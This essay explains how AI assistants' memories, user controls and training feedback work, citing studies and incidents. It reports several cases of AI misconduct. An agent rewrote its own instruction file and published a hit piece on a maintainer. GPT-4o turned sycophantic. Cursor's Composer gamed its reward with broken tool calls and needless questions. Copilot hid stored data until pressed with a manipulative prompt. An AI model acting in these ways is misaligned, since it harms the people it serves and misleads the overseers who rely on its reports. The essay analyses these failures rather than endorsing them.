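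These agents copied records of what they had done, whereas consolidation draws general statements from such records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied consolidation in *More Memory, Worse Agents* and describe a loop they call error reproduction. An agent retrieves a mistaken rule and acts on it, and the system stores a record of the action. Later, a model reads that record to extract lessons and infers the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't end the loop, because the records made under its influence remain. In the law firm, someone could delete the advice about file types and later find that the system had restored it.

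The researchers ran agents built on three different language models through text simulations of household chores, online shopping and science experiments. In each of ten rounds, the agents worked through practice tasks and updated their memories. The researchers then froze the memories and tested the agents on new tasks. Agents that kept plain records of their attempts succeeded on an average of 53.5 per cent of the final tests, compared with 49.0 per cent for agents that kept only the inferred rules and 49.3 per cent for agents that kept both. Plain records did better than rules alone in seven of the nine combinations of model and task.

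The best results, 59.9 per cent on average, came from a design that keeps the records, writes fresh guidance from them for the current task when that seems useful, and then discards the guidance. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues changed only whether the agent discarded the guidance or saved it for later. Saving it made the results worse in all four settings. Success on household chores fell from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent with Llama-4-Scout, but only from 96.0 to 92.7 per cent with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks. This may be because a weaker model writes worse guidance and then keeps using it, though the experiment doesn't test this.

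Pruning the rules didn't reliably help either. AutoRefine, an existing method that scores and prunes what it has learned, did better than the plain store of rules in one of six comparisons and worse in four. AutoRefine also differs from that store in other ways, so better pruning might still help.

The success rates are better supported than the explanation for them. Wang and colleagues found the association between earlier and later rules that would be expected if errors were being reproduced, but they don't claim to have shown that the earlier rules caused the later errors. Xiong and colleagues found that plain records can also pass on mistakes.

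Neither experiment addresses the fair case for consolidation. A person's chats may run to years of text, far more than a model can reread for every question. No user could check it all, but they can at least look at a short profile. Old entries also become wrong if they are never updated, which is how the runner got her menu. The experiments do provide evidence against rewriting a memory from its own earlier rewrites without an unaltered log to go back to.

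Accumulated memory can affect how an agent behaves as well as how capable it is. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined agents that improve themselves through experience, looking separately at changes to the model, its memory, its tools and its way of organising work. It found that safety alignment, roughly a model's trained tendency to avoid harmful behaviour, can weaken as memory accumulates. The problems appeared even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who tests a model carefully before release may still not know how it will behave after it has saved six months of notes.

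### When the agent can edit its own instructions

Some agents can rewrite the text that tells them how to behave, as well as facts about a user or tips for a task. In February 2026 one such agent, under the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands the code. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology.

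The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and shared the file, and Shambaugh reproduced it in a follow-up post. The file addresses the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it is right. Under "The Only Real Rule", it also instructs the agent not to be an asshole. The file ends with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it."

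In the notation used earlier, SOUL.md is part of M, the stored memory. Two things set it apart from a note about a marathon. The agent reads it in every session, whatever the task, so there is no retrieval step that might leave it out. And the model performs the update U while it is following the current version of the file:

S′ = U(S, x(S))

Here S is the file and x(S) is the agent's experience, which depends on S because the instructions affect what the agent does and how people respond. If a line about not standing down entered the file after one argument, it could lead to more arguments, each of which could seem to justify a stronger line. This is the same loop as Wang and colleagues', except that it changes the agent's character rather than its rules for household chores.

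No outsider knows whether that happened here. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person pretending to be an agent did it. If the agent acted without direction, he thinks the operator most likely wrote some of the file and the agent edited and added to it. The misspelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" looks human, but many other lines read like a language model's prose. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed.

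These are the careful guesses of the person the agent attacked, and they rest partly on a file supplied by an anonymous, unverified operator who has a motive to blame the agent. The file contains the instruction "If you change this file, tell the user", so if the agent wrote the combative lines, it should have told the operator. It may not have done so, or the operator may have ignored the message. By their own account, the operator gave replies of five to ten words and told the agent "you respond, dont ask me". It is also possible that the operator wrote the lines. A dated history of the file would probably have shown who did.

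The agent's post about its configuration includes the sentence "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." This isn't evidence of who wrote the file, since a model that reads the file afresh in each session has no separate memory of writing it. But it is right that the authorship is unclear. OpenClaw's developers wrote the default file, which includes an invitation to change it. The operator may have added to it. The model may also have written new lines, possibly influenced by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where, according to the operator, it had spent some time. Any line could have come from any of them, or from several in turn.

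Responsibility is easier to assign than authorship. The operator is answerable for the result, whoever wrote a given line, because they gave an agent public accounts, let it rewrite its own instructions, did not read the post before it went up and kept the agent running for six days afterwards. OpenClaw's developers share some of the blame, since the permission to self-edit came with the software and the operator may never have thought about it, but that doesn't excuse the operator's failure to act during those six days.

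Shambaugh thinks the exact history matters little to the targets of such attacks, because if an agent can drift into this behaviour by chance, anyone can produce it on purpose. But the history matters a good deal for prevention. Checking the file before the agent started would have caught the combative lines if the operator wrote them, but if the agent added them later, somebody would have had to read every edit.

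## What users can see, correct and delete

The runner's dinner menu in August gives her a reason to check what her assistant has stored. She can view the entry about the marathon, correct it, tell the assistant to stop using it, or delete the material it came from. These controls are close together in assistants' settings, so users can easily use one and think they have used another.

### Four acts in ChatGPT

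| Act | What the runner does | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | Opens the memory summary, or asks ChatGPT what it remembers | Everything, including details the summary omits |
| Correcting | Types "I no longer run" into the summary, or edits the saved memory | The chats in which she discussed the marathon |
| Suppressing | Selects "Don't mention this again", or tells ChatGPT not to use the information | The information and its source |
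| Deleting the source | Deletes the chat | Any saved memory made from the chat, and mentions elsewhere |

OpenAI describes the memory summary as a high-level view. It may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. Sensitive information is an obvious candidate, and it is probably what users have most reason to check.

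ChatGPT may also list sources under an answer, such as a past chat, a saved memory or a connected e-mail. Unlike the summary, this list connects a memory to the answer it affected. If the March chat had been linked under the dinner menu, the runner would have seen at once why there was so much pasta, and could have deleted the chat or marked it as not relevant. But OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind an answer, so the marathon could have influenced the menu even if it wasn't listed.

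Suppression is the easiest of the four to mistake for deletion, because when ChatGPT stops mentioning a runner's marathon, it looks to the runner as if the memory has been deleted.

A saved memory can outlive its chat, which makes sense for the many people who delete old chats just to tidy the list. A vegetarian who did so would still want ChatGPT to suggest meals without meat. Someone who deletes a chat because it was embarrassing wants the memory deleted too, but both people use the same button.

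To remove the marathon completely, the runner has to check the summary, her saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in ChatGPT's library and any connected apps. Disconnecting an app stops future access but doesn't delete past chats that used its content. If ChatGPT had found the race organiser's newsletter in her Gmail and discussed it with her, she would have to delete that conversation too. OpenAI says deletions can take time to spread through its systems. When a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, the company schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days.

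A temporary chat avoids most of this work because it doesn't create or update memories. But the user has to know in advance that she will want the assistant to forget.

### Gemini's summary and its change history

Google introduced a similar page for Gemini in November 2026. Until then, the settings had shown only what users had explicitly asked Gemini to remember, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026). Some users had complained on Google's developer forum that they couldn't edit or delete individual memories, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page That Lets Users See, Edit & Delete*.

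The new Memory summary sorts what Gemini has learned about a user under headings such as career and travel. Users can rewrite or delete any line, or type an instruction, for example to remove an old phone number. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* found that Gemini was confused about some of the reviewer's interests and the experiments he had run on it. He writes that users can correct such errors by describing the problem, and that Gemini asks follow-up questions when a request is unclear.

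Gemini also keeps a dated history of changes to its memory. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes this as a record of the user's own edits, while GoogleWatchBlog says it also shows when the system added or changed information. If GoogleWatchBlog is right, Gemini has an advantage over ChatGPT's summary, for which OpenAI mentions no version history. The runner could then see that the marathon entry was five months old. But the reviewers describe no link from an entry to the chat it came from, so she would still have to search her March chats to find out what she had said.

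The four acts are separate in Gemini too. Removing a line from the summary doesn't delete the original conversation, which users can review and delete under a different setting called Keep Activity. Turning Memory off stops Gemini from learning new facts but doesn't delete the old ones, whereas ChatGPT has a single command that turns memory off and deletes the information in the summary. Engadget describes Gemini's summary as a list of major details, so it may be incomplete in the same way as ChatGPT's.

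Google officially offers the summary of what Gemini remembers about a user only to adults in the United States with a paid plan. However, Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* reports opening it on a free account. Users without the summary must rely mainly on deleting chats.

### An audit of five assistants

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether companies' controls work on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Replika, a companion chatbot, in June and July 2026. They invented two people and gave them 83 kinds of personal attribute in 11 categories, from a favourite food to a passport number, a medical condition and a history of self-harm. The details were plausible but rare, so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them.

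A program then typed these people's messages into free accounts on the assistants' ordinary websites. In each conversation the person wanted help with something, such as an e-mail or a budget, and revealed details along the way without asking the assistant to remember them.

To find out what had gone into memory, the researchers deleted the chats but left memory on. They then read the memory page where one was available, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute by name. An attribute counted as stored if any of these checks found it. For the deletion test, they deleted everything the settings allowed, waited 48 hours and asked again. The whole study took about 3,800 sessions.

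| Assistant | Attributes stored without a request | Attributes on the memory page | Gap between the page and questions about each attribute | Direct questions answered correctly after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 31.3 points | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 34.9 points | 23.8% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | 9.6 points | 13.4% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.0 points | 0.6% |
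| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 30.1 points | 0.0% |
| Mean | 48.9% | 20.7% | 21.2 points | 12.9% |

Replika's storage figure follows from the mean for all five. The means for the memory page and for deletion are simple averages of the figures above them. The gap and the memory page figure can add up to less than the storage figure, because the storage figure includes attributes that only one of the three checks found.

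In Jarin and colleagues' study, the memory pages showed about 21 per cent of the attributes on average, while the three checks together found about 49 per cent. The pages therefore left out more than half of what the assistants could still produce, though the paper summarises the gap as around 20 per cent. ChatGPT, for instance, revealed one person's drug use, which its memory page didn't mention.

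Claude's page showed as many attributes as direct questions revealed, though not exactly the same ones. Claude stored the fewest attributes, but it stored all the financial ones. Gemini and Copilot showed none. Gemini's result is partly out of date because its page then listed only what users had asked it to remember, and these users had asked for nothing. Gemini's new summary may have narrowed the gap for those who can open it.

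OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but this was a poor substitute for a complete page of memories. A general question revealed 31 per cent of the attributes from ChatGPT, compared with about 71 per cent when the researchers asked about each one. For Claude, the general question revealed only 6 per cent, far fewer than its page showed. Specific questions revealed more, but they help only users who already suspect what the system has stored. A user whose memory wrongly lists limited mobility would be unlikely to ask about it. A denial also proves little, because Copilot denied knowing one person's date of birth and then revealed it when the researchers used a more manipulative prompt.

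Information that users can't see can still affect what an assistant does. In a small demonstration, researchers prompted Gemini to send e-mails to other people, and in about 32 per cent of tests it disclosed a stored detail that the current conversation hadn't mentioned. Users can also add to memory without meaning to. Average storage rose from 49 to 58 per cent when invented users pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this".

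The deletion figures are not directly comparable with the storage figures, because storage counts an attribute if the assistant produced it even once, while the last column gives the share of all answers that were correct. The difference between ChatGPT's 80.7 per cent for storage and 26.7 per cent after deletion therefore doesn't show how much deletion removed. A fairer comparison is with the same direct questions after the researchers had deleted the chats but before they emptied the memory. ChatGPT then answered 35.0 per cent correctly, so emptying its memory removed only about a quarter of the leakage. Copilot fell from 24.8 to 23.8 per cent, and Claude from 10.1 to 0.6 per cent.

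After deletion, ChatGPT could still reveal that one person had ulcerative colitis, had experienced harassment and was estranged from their parents. Replika could still reveal details about mental health and self-harm.

### How far to trust the audit

Timing is the main difficulty. Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours because providers warn that deletions take time to spread, but OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to remove some of what ChatGPT learns from past chats. The audit is good evidence that ChatGPT could still use deleted information after two days, but it didn't test whether that was still true after two months. Even a two-day delay is a serious failure for someone who shares an account with a partner and has just deleted a conversation about leaving them.

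Gemini's results suggest that the delay matters. The researchers' Gemini account had no option to delete all memories, so for the deletion test they repeated the steps they had already used to delete its chats. Gemini answered 10.3 per cent of direct questions correctly in the earlier test and none in the later one. Since the steps were the same, the extra time is the most natural explanation. If so, some of what the researchers count as hidden memory may have been chats that Google hadn't finished deleting.

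Copilot's figures also look unstable. In the pasted-text version of the study, it stored more attributes than in the first version (65.1 per cent against 39.8), but after deletion it answered a smaller share of direct questions (1.9 per cent against 23.8). A permanent flaw in Copilot's deletion should have appeared both times. It seems more likely that the first deletion hadn't taken effect when the researchers asked their questions, although the study's results aren't enough to confirm this.

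Two invented people are too few to average out such oddities. They also shared an unusual amount of private information in about 13 conversations each, and assistants may save less from someone who mostly asks about spreadsheets. All the accounts were free, so the results may not hold for paid versions with different memory features.

The grading is more reliable. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged the answers, but it only had to compare each one with a known detail, and it matched the human labels for 99 per cent of a sample of 500 responses. A 1 per cent error rate can't explain ChatGPT's 26.7 per cent, though it could easily explain the difference between Claude's 0.6 per cent and Gemini's zero.

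These figures don't distinguish an assistant that has forgotten a detail from one that knows it but refuses to reveal it. Gemini cited privacy or safety rules in 27.5 per cent of its responses to the more manipulative prompts, the highest rate of the five assistants, so its low figures may partly reflect caution. A reliable refusal gives a user some protection against other people extracting her secrets, but it doesn't stop the assistant from using them when it gives her advice.

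### Why deleting the original isn't enough

Some deletions fail because the system has already copied the information into a saved memory or a profile.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study hosted by the software company Workday, measured this effect in an experimental memory system. They hid a random code, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in one message of a long chat history. The system kept the user's messages word for word, or also condensed them into key facts or one-sentence summaries. The researchers then deleted the code in several ways and tried to make a language model reveal it. These are the results for the version that kept key facts, with two different models:

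| What the system did | Code recoverable with Gemma 3 12B | Code recoverable with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Deleted the code from the original messages only | 21% | 22% |
| Deleted it there and rewrote the summary from the cleaned messages | 0% | 0% |
| Removed it from every copy and dropped any empty entries | 0% | 0% |
| Replaced it in every copy with a redaction mark | 0% | 0% |

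Deleting the code from the messages worked every time when the system had kept only the messages, but made no measurable difference once the system had also written a summary.

Most of the summaries had already dropped the random code because it was hardly a key fact, so the researchers could recover it only about 20 per cent of the time even before anyone deleted anything. The low recovery rate therefore doesn't mean that four out of five deletions succeeded. Where the summary had kept the code, deleting the original achieved essentially nothing. Summaries tend to keep facts like a marathon, so the chance that the runner's deletion would fail could be far higher than 20 per cent.

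The deletion tests used only 50 cases, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people and models can paraphrase real facts, unlike random codes. The three methods that tied at zero may therefore perform differently on real facts. A program can search every copy for XQ7-VIOLET-3829 and redact it, but if "training for a marathon" has become "prefers high-carbohydrate dinners", a search for "marathon" would miss it. Rewriting the summary from the remaining chats should remove that line, provided the marathon was its only basis. Rewriting therefore looks like the better method for ordinary facts about people, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

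To rewrite the summaries that depend on a deleted chat, a system has to know which ones they are. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab that keeps such links. When its background process merges several records, the new memory points back to the records that support it, so the system could in principle use these links to find every memory that draws on a deleted chat.

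But keeping good provenance also leaves more data to delete. When a newer fact replaces an older one, MindMemOS can move the old version to an archive that ordinary retrieval ignores. This helps users who want to undo a bad rewrite, but not those who wanted the old version gone. A change history that displays the earlier text has the same drawback. A system can satisfy both groups by keeping old versions after a correction and destroying them after a deletion, which is another reason to treat the two requests differently.

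### How a complaint becomes a change in memory

Sometimes people want an assistant to have certain information but are unhappy with how it uses it. Hindustan Times describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah whose chatbot's memory included his wife and three children. After he and his wife separated, he had to tell the chatbot so that it wouldn't include her in plans for a trip.

By his account, the chatbot then "wouldn't let go of" the divorce. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin, and when he complained about a bad day at work, it blamed the divorce for his stress. He told it, "I wasn't trying to have you opine about my divorce at every chance."

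He needed a rule about when the divorce was relevant, and none of the four acts quite provides one. A memory page would show him a true statement, so he would have nothing to correct. If he deleted it, the chatbot might include his wife in his holiday plans again. Suppression comes closest, and Google says Gemini users can now block specific information from resurfacing without turning personalisation off. But a chatbot that stopped mentioning the divorce could still plan him a lighter week because of it, and he would be less likely to notice.

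Liang and colleagues try to derive such rules from ordinary conversation. MindMemOS accepts explicit feedback, in which a user tells the memory system what to change. It also looks for implicit feedback, in which the user, like Del Rosario, corrects the assistant without mentioning memory. A background process reads recent sessions, finds the corrections and judges how widely each applies. It then searches for the relevant memories and decides whether to add, update or delete one, or do nothing.

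The system sorts corrections into three groups: those for the current task only, those for certain situations, and lasting ones. Two of the examples below come from Del Rosario's experience. The other is a hypothetical case from Google, in which Gemini wrongly inferred from hundreds of a man's golf course photos that he loved golf, when he was there for his son.

| Correction | Where it applies | Suitable change to memory | Result of a wrong judgement |
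|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't plan to follow his diet on this trip | The current task | None | If the system makes it lasting, it stops helping him lose weight |
| He doesn't want to hear about the divorce when he discusses work | Certain situations | A note that states the condition | If the system treats it as a one-off, the divorce comes up again next week |
| He doesn't like golf | Everywhere | Replace the false entry | If the system treats it as a one-off, the golf suggestions return |

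A one-off correction can still lead to a deletion in MindMemOS. If the system had wrongly saved "isn't following a diet" as a lasting fact, the correction could help it find and delete that entry.

A complaint can fail to produce a correction at any of these steps. The system may not recognise it as a correction, particularly if the user is sarcastic or changes the subject. It may misjudge where the correction applies, or find only one of several entries about the divorce. It may also choose the wrong action. If it responded to Del Rosario by adding "the user is sensitive about his divorce", its memory would contain two entries about the divorce, and a search for something related to stress could easily return both. The article doesn't explain what happened inside his chatbot, but an assistant can apologise in one conversation without changing anything that affects later ones.

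There is little evidence that MindMemOS handles complaints well. Liang and colleagues give one example, in which the system predicts which invitation a woman would accept for a free Saturday afternoon. It first chose board games with two or three friends. After the feedback process had drawn more specific memories from her earlier remarks about social plans, it chose the expected answer, coffee and a visit to a thrift shop with one friend. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single case doesn't establish a general improvement. The example also doesn't show how often the system mistakes a passing complaint for a permanent wish.

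Even if implicit feedback becomes accurate, it still changes memory without the user asking, and she may not know that it has. A complaint made on a bad day could alter the advice she gets for months. On the other hand, people who complain to an assistant usually expect it to remember the complaint, and few will repeat it on the settings page. Since corrections are presumably much rarer than the remarks an assistant might save, the system could ask a short question before it saves a rule, such as whether Del Rosario wanted it to consider the divorce only when planning family trips.

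Del Rosario began using separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, and an anonymous mode for anything sensitive. OpenAI offers something similar within one product for some workplace accounts, where a project's chats can refer only to other chats in the same project. This separation doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement about what is relevant, but it has a drawback for him. He is dealing with his mother's death, the divorce, his children and his job, and he values the chatbot partly because it is sometimes the only one with the full picture.

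## Who corrects the underlying model

Del Rosario's chatbot may have kept returning to his divorce because of how its memory described him. The model may also tend to attribute stress to any personal fact available. He could edit the memory himself, but only the developer can change that tendency, by adjusting the model's weights. The corrections that guide the adjustment come from paid raters, users, written principles and, increasingly, other AI systems.

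### From one comparison to new weights

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company adjusts a ChatGPT model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model first learns to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, using a set of reward signals to score the model's responses to prompts.

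One common signal is a reward model, a second model that developers fit to people's choices between answers. Suppose a rater reads two answers to the question "I've torn a knee ligament, so when can I run again?" Answer a is a cheerful assurance that the user will be running in six weeks. Answer b is that it depends on the ligament and the tear, and that she should ask her physio. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the two scores yield a prediction of the rater's choice:

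P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b))))

Here exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the more a's score exceeds b's, the closer the probability gets to 1. If the reward model starts with scores of 1.2 for a and 0.2 for b, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73.

The rater, a sports doctor, chooses b. The reward model had given that choice a probability of 0.27, so the fitting process lowers r(a) and raises r(b). If it moved each score by 0.4, they would become 0.8 and 0.6, and the predicted probability of choosing a would drop to 0.55. Real steps are much smaller, but each one also changes the scores of similar answers, because the reward model is itself a network of adjustable numbers. The doctor's choice can therefore affect answers about ankles and shoulders that she never sees. Once the reward model is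 ready, it scores the language model's new answers without her, and training changes the language model's weights to raise those scores.

The formula includes the rater's choice but not her reason for it. If a rater who knew nothing about knees preferred the cheerful answer, the fitting process would treat her choice the same way. The formula also uses only the difference between the scores, so if both answers are wrong, the less bad one still gains.

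### The people and systems that supply corrections

| Corrector | Who selects it | Instructions it follows | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters and experts | The developer, or a firm it hires | The developer's guidelines | The developer |
| Users | Mostly themselves, by using the product and rating answers | None in particular | The developer |
| Written principles | The developer's staff, who write them | None; they instruct the other correctors | The developer, by revising them |
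| AI graders | The developer, or a business customer for its own agents | Written principles or a marking scheme | Whoever runs the grader |

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users, human trainers and researchers among the company's sources of training information. It doesn't explain how OpenAI chooses the trainers or what it asks them to look for. Both affect the result. The trainers may not share most users' views, and a guideline to prefer encouraging answers could have changed even the doctor's choice.

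OpenAI also asks experienced model designers to try each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, but also rely on their own taste. Users don't have the Model Spec in mind when they rate answers, and their thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, kind or just short.

The developer decides how much each reward signal counts, so it can overrule all of these people without rejecting anyone's judgement outright. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the balance of reward signals in ChatGPT and had to withdraw the updated model within days.

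### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what happened, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

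The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal makes up 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If its share falls to 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, even though no one has told the model to flatter and each answer's score on each signal is unchanged.

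OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally showed good results. But none of the evaluations it required before a launch specifically measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations focused on harm that malicious users might do with the model, whereas flattery mostly harms well-meaning people.

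OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the new version, given to a small group of users, with the old one. Those users seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it measured much the same approval that the signal had trained the model to win.

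The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style. None explicitly mentioned sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company had to choose between a few people's unease and good numbers from users. It went with the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

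OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. The change reduced the worst effects without altering the weights. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

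OpenAI's two explanations differ in emphasis. On 29 April, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May, it blamed the combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. If the second explanation is right, removing the new ratings signal might not have been enough. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the cause remains a well-informed guess. Memory's role is also uncertain. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

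Rolling back the update restored the old weights but did not remove anything the updated model had written elsewhere. If the sycophantic model had saved "User has a brilliant business plan" to someone's memory that weekend, the entry would still have been there on Tuesday. Neither account mentions a check for such entries.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it was exploring ways to use broader public feedback to shape ChatGPT's default behaviour. The promise about blocking launches matters most, because the testers had noticed something in April but lacked the authority to stop the release.

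### When chats and memories become training data

Users can influence the weights without rating anything, because both OpenAI and Anthropic may train on ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* give the current rules.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Training setting on personal accounts | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | On by default at sign-up for Free, Pro and Max |
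| Material covered | Chats and saved memories | Whole chats and coding sessions |
| Use that can continue when the setting is off | Sessions in special-access programmes such as Daybreak | Chats flagged for safety review |
| After a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The whole conversation may go into training | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Chats left out of training | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |
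| Business accounts | Excluded by default | Governed by separate terms |

OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* is the source for including saved memories. Anthropic's list of what it may use covers conversations, custom styles and preferences, and excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copies it into the chat. The list doesn't mention stored memories, so it is unclear whether a memory the model reads during a chat counts as part of that chat.

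ChatGPT has separate settings for training and memory, so a user who turns memory off may still be supplying training data, and ChatGPT may still hold a detailed profile of someone who has turned training off. Further switches cover voice recordings and the working environments of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Daybreak exception has a narrower purpose, since OpenAI says it needs those sessions to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

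Anthropic's default is fairly recent. The company used to train on such data only if users had switched the option on, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice, and existing users did have to make one by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. But Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reports that new users find the option already on. People who click through a sign-up page have agreed in a much weaker sense than people who went looking for the setting. If users agree, Anthropic also keeps their new or resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days.

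Opting out doesn't undo finished training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, it also doesn't remove a user's data from training that has already begun, but the company will leave her stored chats out of future training. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI makes a similar promise about new conversations.

Under the rule about ratings, people who have opted out of training can't rate an answer and be sure that the conversation will stay out of training. If the runner presses thumbs-down on her August dinner menu to report a bad answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including whatever else she discussed.

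Her rating could also correct the wrong thing, since the mistake was in her stored memory and not in the model's planning. Training that treated the menu as a bad answer would push the weights away from sensible planning. One rating would make no noticeable difference, but training on thousands of complaints caused by stale memories might teach the model to pay less attention to all memories, including accurate ones. To prevent this, the developer has to record which memories the model saw and work out whether each complaint was about them.

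### Training on live use

OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can update its coding model, Composer, several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's work with the current version. Software in the editor converts their reactions, such as keeping the model's edit or sending a dissatisfied reply, into reward signals. The company calculates new weights from these signals, runs automatic tests to catch serious declines, and releases the new version if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours. This speed helps the training because the feedback is about the version being adjusted rather than an older one that behaved differently.

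In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent. The model also responded about a tenth faster. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margin of error. They also don't discuss whether users knew their reactions were training the model.

During training, Cursor's model Composer twice learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor had been discarding examples in which it called a tool incorrectly. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, when part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead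 of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Otherwise, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, since real users want their tasks done and each trick becomes a kind of bug report. This is partly right, because a simulated test can reward a useless answer indefinitely, whereas a programmer whose code doesn't run will usually react. But they caught the excess of questions by monitoring the model, and they don't say that users complained about it. Their argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want". Training with real users doesn't guarantee this, since the GPT-4o users gave good ratings to a model that was bad for them.

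Cursor's method is more defensible for programming than it would be for a general assistant, because code is easier to judge than life advice. Even so, a programmer may keep an edit because she hasn't found the bug in it yet. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the GPT-4o release to recognise its mistake. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 14 versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before.

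### Written principles

Ratings and edits cover only situations that users have judged, so developers also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. Anthropic staff wrote it, with contributions from outside reviewers. It includes some firm prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, but relies more on explained principles than on rules. Anthropic describes it as the "final authority", meaning that any other training or instruction should be consistent with it.

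A document can't change weights until something turns it into training examples. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude does some of this itself by using the constitution to produce synthetic training data. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) adds that the company uses the document to rank responses. In the knee example, a model could read a principle about honesty, compare the two answers and choose b. Its choice could then enter the reward formula as the doctor's did.

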